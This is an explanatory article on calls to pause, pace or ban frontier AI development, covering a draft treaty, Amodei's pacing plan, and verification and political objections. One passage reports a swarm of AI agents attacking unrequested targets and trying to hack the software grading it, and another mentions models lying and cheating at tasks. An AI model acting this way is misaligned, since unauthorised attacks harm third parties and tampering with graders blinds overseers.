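# Public and expert support for limiting AI, and whether limits can be enforced

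## What limiting AI means, and the steps from agreement to control

Limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules that restrict which systems people may build, how quickly, or on what conditions. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and the few companies able to make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The most restrictive proposals concern superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. A limit can be legally binding or rest on a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise by a company or state that carries no legal penalty if broken. Few binding limits exist, although many people now say they want limits of some kind, including, since September 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies.

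The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, launched the first of the public appeals, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March 2023, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" but offered no method of verifying it. It drew 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics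 and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed; Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers. The statement proposed no measures, which may be why people who were building the systems could sign it, and it committed them to nothing specific. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for an outright prohibition. Its signers included Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) recorded. The list has since grown to 134,015 names, but no government has enacted the prohibition. The next large appeal came from AI company staff, who in July 2026 asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development,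 should that become necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

### Kinds of limit

These appeals asked for different things, but the differences are easy to miss because a phrase like "slow down AI" can refer to at least five measures.

The mildest limit is a safety standard, which lets a company build what it likes but regulates how, for example by requiring it to assess risks or secure its systems against theft. Some American states already have laws of this general type. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three of them described recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies as a warning shot and called on the laboratories to work together on the risk.

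Mandatory testing before release gives someone other than the company the power to block a model. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, has asked for a national law of this kind, with power to block the most advanced models if they prove unsafe. Testing required only at release does not restrict how a company uses a model internally before then, for instance to design the next model. The usual comparison with the approval of new drugs is therefore imperfect, because a drug does little harm in the manufacturer's warehouse.

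Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, by shared standards or caps, without stopping it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more exactly as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Advocates of pacing chiefly fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop improved versions of themselves with little human work, so that progress runs much faster than anyone can test or correct it. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects explanations of the word from supporters of the July 2026 letter. One compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car. Another, the policy writer Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, so for some signers pacing does not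 mean less progress than at present.

A pause stops some activity, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met, and its scope can be quite narrow. The 2023 letter would have left alone most AI research and every product already on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the actors affected as "a very small pool". Senator Bernie Sanders went further in August 2026, when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development, without giving an end date.

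The last of these limits is a ban on superintelligence. Almost none of the prominent appeals ask for a permanent one. The 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition: broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Its signers disagree about whether this is a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text supports either reading, because it does not specify who would certify the consensus or measure the buy-in. If the conditions were never met, the prohibition would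 in effect be permanent.

Another difficulty with the ban is that nobody knows how large a training effort would produce a dangerous system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out what the ban would require in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as likely to end in human extinction. Because of the uncertainty, they chose a cautious limit, slightly below the scale at which companies had already trained some widely used models by 2025. They expect that the halt could last for decades. In practice, a ban on superintelligence, which does not yet exist, would therefore be a legally binding ban or open-ended pause on AI development above a stated level, including work that companies do now. A person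 could sincerely support banning superintelligence but strongly oppose halting current work.

People who favour one of these measures do not reliably favour the others. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the mathematician Olle Häggström would both say that AI development should slow down, but they disagree about stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the car stopped.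 As a first voluntary step towards a speed limit, Anthropic promised not to use each new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after its training. Häggström compares this to slowing down to 85 km/h.

People who accept a stronger measure don't always accept the weaker ones. Ball signed the pacing letter, but earlier in 2026 he had written in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that he did not support imposing safety standards on frontier models at that time, because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones.

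### How companies make a frontier model

How companies make AI models determines which of these limits anyone could check. Developers use specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, housed in data centres with the electricity and cooling to run them. During a training run, the chips process a vast body of data, mostly text, and at each pass an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A frontier model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Engineers do not write the model's behaviour by hand and, as Scher and colleagues stress, cannot reliably work it out from the weights afterwards, which is one reason for testing models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, take work at this scale to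 mean thousands of chips running for several months. The amount of calculation used is called compute, and researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations.

When training ends, the developer has a file containing the model's weights. It can make any number of copies and run them, on the same kinds of chips used for training, to answer questions or carry out tasks. It can keep the file on its own machines and sell access, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

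Chips are the easiest of these ingredients to count. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, fit on a portable drive, and people can share a better training method in conversation. Chips are physical objects, and the advanced ones come from a short chain of suppliers. They are also expensive. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a frontier developer needs thousands. A building full of them draws enough power to be conspicuous. For these reasons, proposals to check on AI development usually start from the hardware. The Future of Life Institute was already suggesting in 2023 that a pause might apply to training runs above some threshold of compute.

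Counting chips has limits. The same chip can train a new model or run an old one, so an inspector who knows where it is must still find out what it is being used for. Methods also improve, which lets a developer build a more capable model with the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well as hardware. Restricting research is much more intrusive, and ideas are much harder to track than chips.

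### From agreement to control

Suppose that a large majority wants one of these limits. Several things must still happen before anyone's behaviour changes against their will:

1. People share a preference for the limit.
2. Somebody writes a rule that expresses it, with a threshold, the measured level at which the rule begins to apply.
3. The parties accept the rule: a legislature passes it, or states sign and ratify it.
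4. Somebody detects violations.
5. Somebody stops the violators.

Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The 2023 letter got no further than the first. Within days, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed a request to halt systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and the Institute was answering complaints that nobody knew what the phrase meant. It replied that the pause could "for example" apply above a level of compute, which was a sensible suggestion but left others to write the rule. Even a written rule would not guarantee safety. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a company trained its model with fewer than a given number of operations, but somebody would still need to show that staying under that number makes the model safe.

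Scher and colleagues have reached the second step on paper by drafting a complete treaty with commentary. They say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

The fourth step is verification, or checking that another party is keeping to a rule. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this for AI. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies) and could begin with relatively little preparation. The other three rely on features inside the chips or devices attached to them, and a determined cheat could probably get around these until engineers have done much more work. On this account, states that signed an agreement tomorrow would have to rely mostly on the first three.

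Enforcement, the fifth step, means stopping or punishing a known violation. Verification can reveal a violation but does not by itself stop it. The two can overlap, since a chip that reports how its owner is using it might also be built to block prohibited uses. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any verification device that doubles as an enforcement tool. They also note that a state that turns inspectors away could be presumed guilty, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would not settle how to respond to the refusal.

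Sanders's letter of August 2026 shows the last two steps failing together in a case that involved only promises. He quoted the companies' own commitments to stop. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its ability to scale up its models outpaced its safety procedures, and OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would halt further development at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders wrote that this moment had come. OpenAI had just invoked its critical threshold for a model called Astra. According to thezvi, it locked the model down and took some extra precautions, but Altman made clear that he still meant to release it soon. Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on what counts as a strong safeguard, and no outside body had the authority to decide that or act on the answer, so Sanders could only threaten legislation.

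The numbered order is slightly misleading because governments and companies consider the later steps when deciding on the earlier ones. A government that expects its rival to cheat undetected has good reason not to sign an agreement. Baker and colleagues argue that even states alarmed by AI may refuse to restrain themselves under those conditions. A company unsure whether its competitors will comply is in much the same position. Weakness at the fourth or fifth step can therefore cause problems at the third, where they look like a lack of political will.

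The difficulty of each step also depends on the kind of limit. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) summarises an essay in which Amodei ranked possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries by feasibility. He put a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, first, followed by shared testing before release and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The limits that governments are most willing to sign may be among the more laborious to verify. An inspector policing a halt on large training runs has to find one kind of activity, while an inspector policing a testing rule has to establish which model the company trained, what data and code it used, and whether the test results came from that model.

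## The case for binding limits

People who want binding limits on AI mostly agree that companies are improving their systems faster than anyone is learning to make them safe, and that one company cannot solve this by slowing down. They disagree about what the law should do. Some want a binding halt to development above a stated level, while others want to pace it. The proposed halt has the more complete legal text, but several people who run AI companies support pacing.

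### The draft treaty for a halt

The fullest proposal for a halt is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Their case begins with the claim that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. They point out that governments already impose strict safeguards, for example on nuclear power, against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They think the danger from AI is much greater than 10%, but they intend the argument to work for readers who accept only that figure.

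The draft has fifteen articles. Article I bars each member from developing or deploying superintelligence and requires it to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Because nobody knows where the point of no return is, it also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the article presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

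Article III puts the United States and China in charge. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that does the daily work. Other states could join the treaty, but only the Council could amend it. These states would join mainly for access to hardware, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Scher and colleagues expect that the two powers together could bring in nearly every other country. They suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, accept inspections without being a party to the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

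Article IV limits training by the number of operations used:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the upper line. Companies could keep running them but could not train any of them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues say they would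 rather limit what a model can do than the computation used to train it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits, because a hidden cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned level, compared with less than three hours for a cluster of 100,000 (see the last column of the table). The treaty would also require monitoring of chip factories and allow the Council to cap annual production, so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

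The most unusual part of the draft is Article VIII, which restricts research. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the research that the technical body prohibits. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. This boundary would be hard to enforce, because a training method invented for a drug-discovery model may also work on a general one. The draft leaves such cases to a division of the technical body. Scher and colleagues find a precedent in a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had discovered it. They acknowledge that courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional.

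Most of the remaining articles cover verification, disputes and violators, with military action as the last resort. Article XIII provides for testing models trained within the limits to see whether the limits are still low enough. Article XIV provides for a review conference every three years. Under Article XV, the treaty has no end date. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

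Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. They outline six stages, which they offer as an illustration, not a recommendation. In the first, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year and notify each other before large training runs. Negotiated limits and trials of verification would follow, and the full treaty would not apply until the fourth stage. The fifth stage would be for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and the sixth, if that succeeds, for building it. The conditions for lifting the ban might include a research field with a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, which means making an AI's goals and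 behaviour match what people intend. Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement, is pressing governments to act.

### Why its authors reject anything weaker

The draft would require a great deal, and Scher and colleagues concede most of its drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, losses to industry, the risk of leaked secrets, and the end of the American lead. They defend each demanding provision by describing what would happen without it.

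They propose global limits because developers outside a narrower pause would catch up. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would do so in around six months if the United States paused alone. If the two countries stopped together but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The treaty would ban research because a cap on computation alone would stop working as training became more efficient. Historically, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen each year to a third of the previous year's figure. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations when the treaty begins would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Nobody would have to report a training run of that size, and 16 chips could complete it in about three days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design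 on which current language models are based, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. With only a cap on computation, the authorities would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

This is a strong argument against relying on a compute cap for decades. It is weaker for the first few years, because the historical rate comes from a period when companies were competing hard and had ever more chips for experiments. The treaty's other provisions would probably lower the rate even if research stayed legal, though nobody knows by how much.

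They also reject a short pause. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, they say, but it might not be enough, and it is easier to end a long halt early than to extend a short one. Scher and colleagues doubt that companies can shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research, as some hope to do, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly and systems that could may already be too dangerous to trust with it. They reject licensing developers as well, since regulators have no more idea than the companies of how to align a superintelligence.

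Their last objection is to waiting. Once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm or substantially automate AI research, controlling training is no longer enough. Governments must also control what existing models do, which is much more intrusive. The draft largely avoids this because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could not do much by themselves to bring superintelligence closer. That judgement has dated quickly. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a halt on the draft's terms would no longer be sufficient by its own standard, and an adequate one would now have to be more intrusive. Supporters of a halt can fairly treat this as evidence for their warning about delay, but it also makes their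 proposal harder to get accepted.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted a series of messages accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. This went further than the July letter in which employees had asked for "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

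Besides the acceleration, Amodei gave one other reason for changing his mind. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to break into the software that was grading its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and did not treat this one as a single company's failure.

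He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the faults that alignment researchers need to study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

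His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take in order. The first is to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. In practice, this means offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, which assesses AI models, would report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They would also examine how the company trains its models, which a test at release cannot do. Anthropic committed to this step at once and has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI made the same commitment and by December was allowing some form of evaluator access, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

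In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to restrain themselves can run into legal trouble, so Amodei says some of this would need government support.

The third step is international. Amodei ranks possible agreements from a ban on narrow dangerous uses up to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and he compares limits of this kind to caps on missiles. The comparison is apt in one respect, since a missile cap leaves both sides armed and lets them agree without first trusting each other. Scher and colleagues cite a missile treaty for a stricter purpose. They chose START I, the 1991 treaty that capped American and Soviet warheads at 6,000 each, because it required both countries to give up weapons they already had.

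In his second essay, in November, Amodei turned the plan into his five-part outline for American legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes two further conditions. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with it. He also supports three bills on AI chips, whose purpose fits his position that the US should seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls.

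### What the other company heads agreed to

Within days, the heads of several rival companies had endorsed the essay or its aim. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct. Sam Altman of OpenAI said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that slowing down was worth it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, had already written that the company would support international methods for deciding when development should "slow or stop". Satya Nadella of Microsoft also welcomed deliberate pacing, provided that a handful of companies did not control it.

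The statements Huamani collected show less agreement on who should decide. Musk doubts that government officials can judge whether a model is fit for release, and would give competitors a week or two to examine it, since they have a reason to find faults. Hassabis wants a standards body, probably funded by the industry and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Amodei wants legislation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each laboratory has both the incentive and the ability to set a safe pace for itself, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that no new laws were needed. The September statements were evidence of a change of mood among executives, but they were not binding and did not show support for any one rule.

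### Whose interests pacing serves

A company that asks for its own industry to slow down may stand to gain from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning that competition at the time. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

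*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a newsletter about the article, argues that a chief executive's moral concerns and his financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. This argument does not require Amodei to be insincere. The newsletter also takes up the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while evaluators invited in by a company have no comparable penalties to back them. This is a good objection to the voluntary version of the first step, and also an argument for legislation, which Amodei requested two months later.

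Anthropic responds to calls for it to simply stop by arguing that stopping alone would achieve little. In a statement quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Scher and colleagues, who have no product to sell, make the same argument about a pause by one country. Amodei adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, reviewing that record, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

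The November proposals themselves are better evidence than what either side says about motives. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits once it had complied. Amodei opposes both. That makes the most cynical reading less plausible, but a general slowdown would still give an advantage to whoever is ahead.

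### Is slower safe enough?

Advocates of a halt and advocates of pacing do not disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. That is at least as high as the figure Scher and colleagues base their case for a treaty on.

They disagree about whether developers can reduce the risk while they continue to build. Amodei objects to treating the probability of disaster as fixed. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's inner workings, and whether it will hold the model back when something seems wrong, and that the right choices could make the risk very small. Scher and colleagues think this kind of care is not yet possible. Nobody can adjust a model's weights to give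 it a chosen goal, and developers have failed to stop current models from lying to users or cheating at their tasks, which should be far easier problems. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, studying weaker systems for a year or two might make developers more confident without making the more capable systems safe.

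Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", but this weakens his case against a halt, because the draft treaty would leave those models running and researchers could go on studying them. His case for continued development must then depend on his other reasons: the good that better AI would do, and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. The draft addresses the danger by holding China to the same terms and inspections, though this protection depends on how well the inspections work. It has no comparable provision for the lost benefits. A halt lasting decades would postpone any cures that only more capable general models could find, and people would die in the meantime. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think the alternative is likely to be extinction. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that careful work could make the risk very small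 has much less reason to accept it.

Mowshowitz criticizes the middle position on other grounds. He accepts that good safeguards deal with most of the dangers of today's systems, but calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices. He thinks this draws competitors into a race for capability as well as safety, and that a company could set a good example from second place. He also says that nobody has a good plan for what to do with a superintelligence even if it behaved as intended, and that no alignment technique would solve this problem.

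### Stepping stones or substitutes

Both plans begin with modest steps. The first stages that Scher and colleagues describe, which include promises about prohibited uses and information exchanges between the United States and China, would fit among the early steps of Amodei's plan. A government could take these steps without deciding whether it eventually wanted a halt.

The dispute is over whether such agreements would make stronger ones easier or harder to achieve. There is a good case that they would help. Inspectors would gain experience, officials would learn whether the other side keeps its word, and even an incomplete ban could allow time to develop better verification methods. But an agreement may let AI development continue, and Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread, bottlenecks in their supply will loosen, and AI systems will do more of the research. Each of these changes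 would make a later halt harder to enforce. A partial agreement could also use up the political will for a larger one, since a government that has agreed to limit the pace of AI development can tell worried voters that it has acted.

The history of nuclear testing partly supports both views. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons, and a ban on all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. The partial agreements did lead to more ambitious ones, but that took 33 years, during which the nuclear powers continued to test underground. Amodei himself estimated that it would be 6 to 12 months before a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

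## The case against binding limits

Opponents of binding limits fall into two groups, and the same evidence would not persuade both. Some would reject a limit even if every country obeyed it, because they expect it to do more harm than good. Others would accept a limit that worked but doubt that anyone could enforce one. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, sounded closer to the second group in September 2026. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", but not if the United States would lose its edge over China (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A treaty that reliably bound China would address much of his objection, but not President Donald Trump's.

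### The race with China

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and argued that winning would itself help deal with the risks. On 26 September, in remarks recorded in Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and likened fears about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes. He had just finished a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and said he would rather not cooperate with China on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

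One serious argument against binding limits is that a country whose rival has much better AI may be unable to defend its computer networks, or much else. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues on these grounds that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. The argument gets stronger the more powerful one expects AI to become, so people who fear superintelligence can't simply dismiss it. Trump's remark about opening up adds the practical objection that inspections reveal secrets, and the leading country has more of them to lose.

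But this is mostly an argument against the United States slowing down alone. If both countries slowed at the same rate, the United States could stay ahead. A halt at a fixed level would let China catch up to that level, as Scher and colleagues concede, but neither country could then build a system that could overpower the other. Trump's claim that the United States is ahead "by a lot" also weakens his case, since a country with a large lead could delay somewhat without losing it.

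Winning the AI race protects a country from its rivals, but not from an AI system that its own makers cannot control. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, made this point when he warned that racing China "could be equally dangerous". The people asking for a slowdown are themselves part of the race. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models with which the United States is competing.

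The race argument therefore depends on whether China would reciprocate and on whether the winner could control what it had built. There is little public evidence on whether China would reciprocate. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that the development and governance of AI should be a global effort, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, and in the same speech he objected to the "overstretching" of national security. Admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres would be a much larger concession than endorsing global governance in general terms, and the speech is weak evidence that he would make it.

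### What delay would cost

Trump has another objection that does not depend on China. In a September post quoted in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026), he wrote that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". If better AI would speed up medicine, science and the economy, then slowing it would harm people, although nobody can identify which people.

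A rough calculation can compare the lives that delaying AI would lose with those it would save. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is a generous assumption for the near future, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A 50-year delay would have to lower it by more than 3.75 points. Someone who starts from the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues use could accept either delay, provided that the 50-year one removed more than a third of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could accept only the one-year delay, and only if it removed most of the risk.

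Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject calculations of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that estimates of AI risk have no proper foundation. An insurer can price a car policy using records of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their complaint about false precision is fair, but it also applies to estimates of AI's benefits, and they acknowledge that nobody can reliably quantify the downsides of restrictions. A government that declines to act because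 the estimates are uncertain is still choosing to accept the risk, however large it turns out to be.

How much people would lose from limits on AI depends on how many of its benefits require more capable models rather than wider use of existing ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who oppose restriction, criticise resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Those are limits on use, and a cap on frontier training could still allow both products. The paper also argues that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. If that is right, delaying more capable models by a year would delay most cures by much less than a year, and reforming drug trials might do patients more good than a more capable model.

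Supporters of pacing do not claim that it has no downsides. Even Sam Altman said that safety measures such as monitoring "have significant costs", in remarks collected by Huamani. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that slowing development would make progress smoother and ultimately faster. That is plausible if the alternative is a disaster followed by a panicked ban, but it cannot justify a halt lasting decades.

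### Leaving safety to the companies

The industry leaders who rejected the September calls mostly accept that AI can be dangerous, but they think the warnings are exaggerated or that companies already have good reasons to be careful. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and that companies should put their engineers to work on safety instead of frightening people. Weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). The two statements are compatible, but zero risk is a remarkable thing to be sure of, and Huang offered no evidence for it. He also sells the chips whose use most proposals would restrict, so his motives deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's.

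Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have commercial reasons to make AI safe. An AI agent that ignores its user's wishes is a bad product, and people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). A company that causes serious damage can also expect lawsuits. As an example of self-restraint, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent for several months to make it safe. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote in a post (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He agreed that companies should not race towards recursive self-improvement, and proposed that they commit most of their computing power to serving users. But he objected to coordination, telling NBC it was unnecessary because there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get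 this right" (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and now co-chairman of a White House advisory council, wrote that the companies that had asked for help should slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (quoted in Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He told an interviewer that the alarm was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He wants to discipline the companies through product liability, with no system of approvals. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has already chosen strict liability rules for such products, due to start on 9 December 2026.

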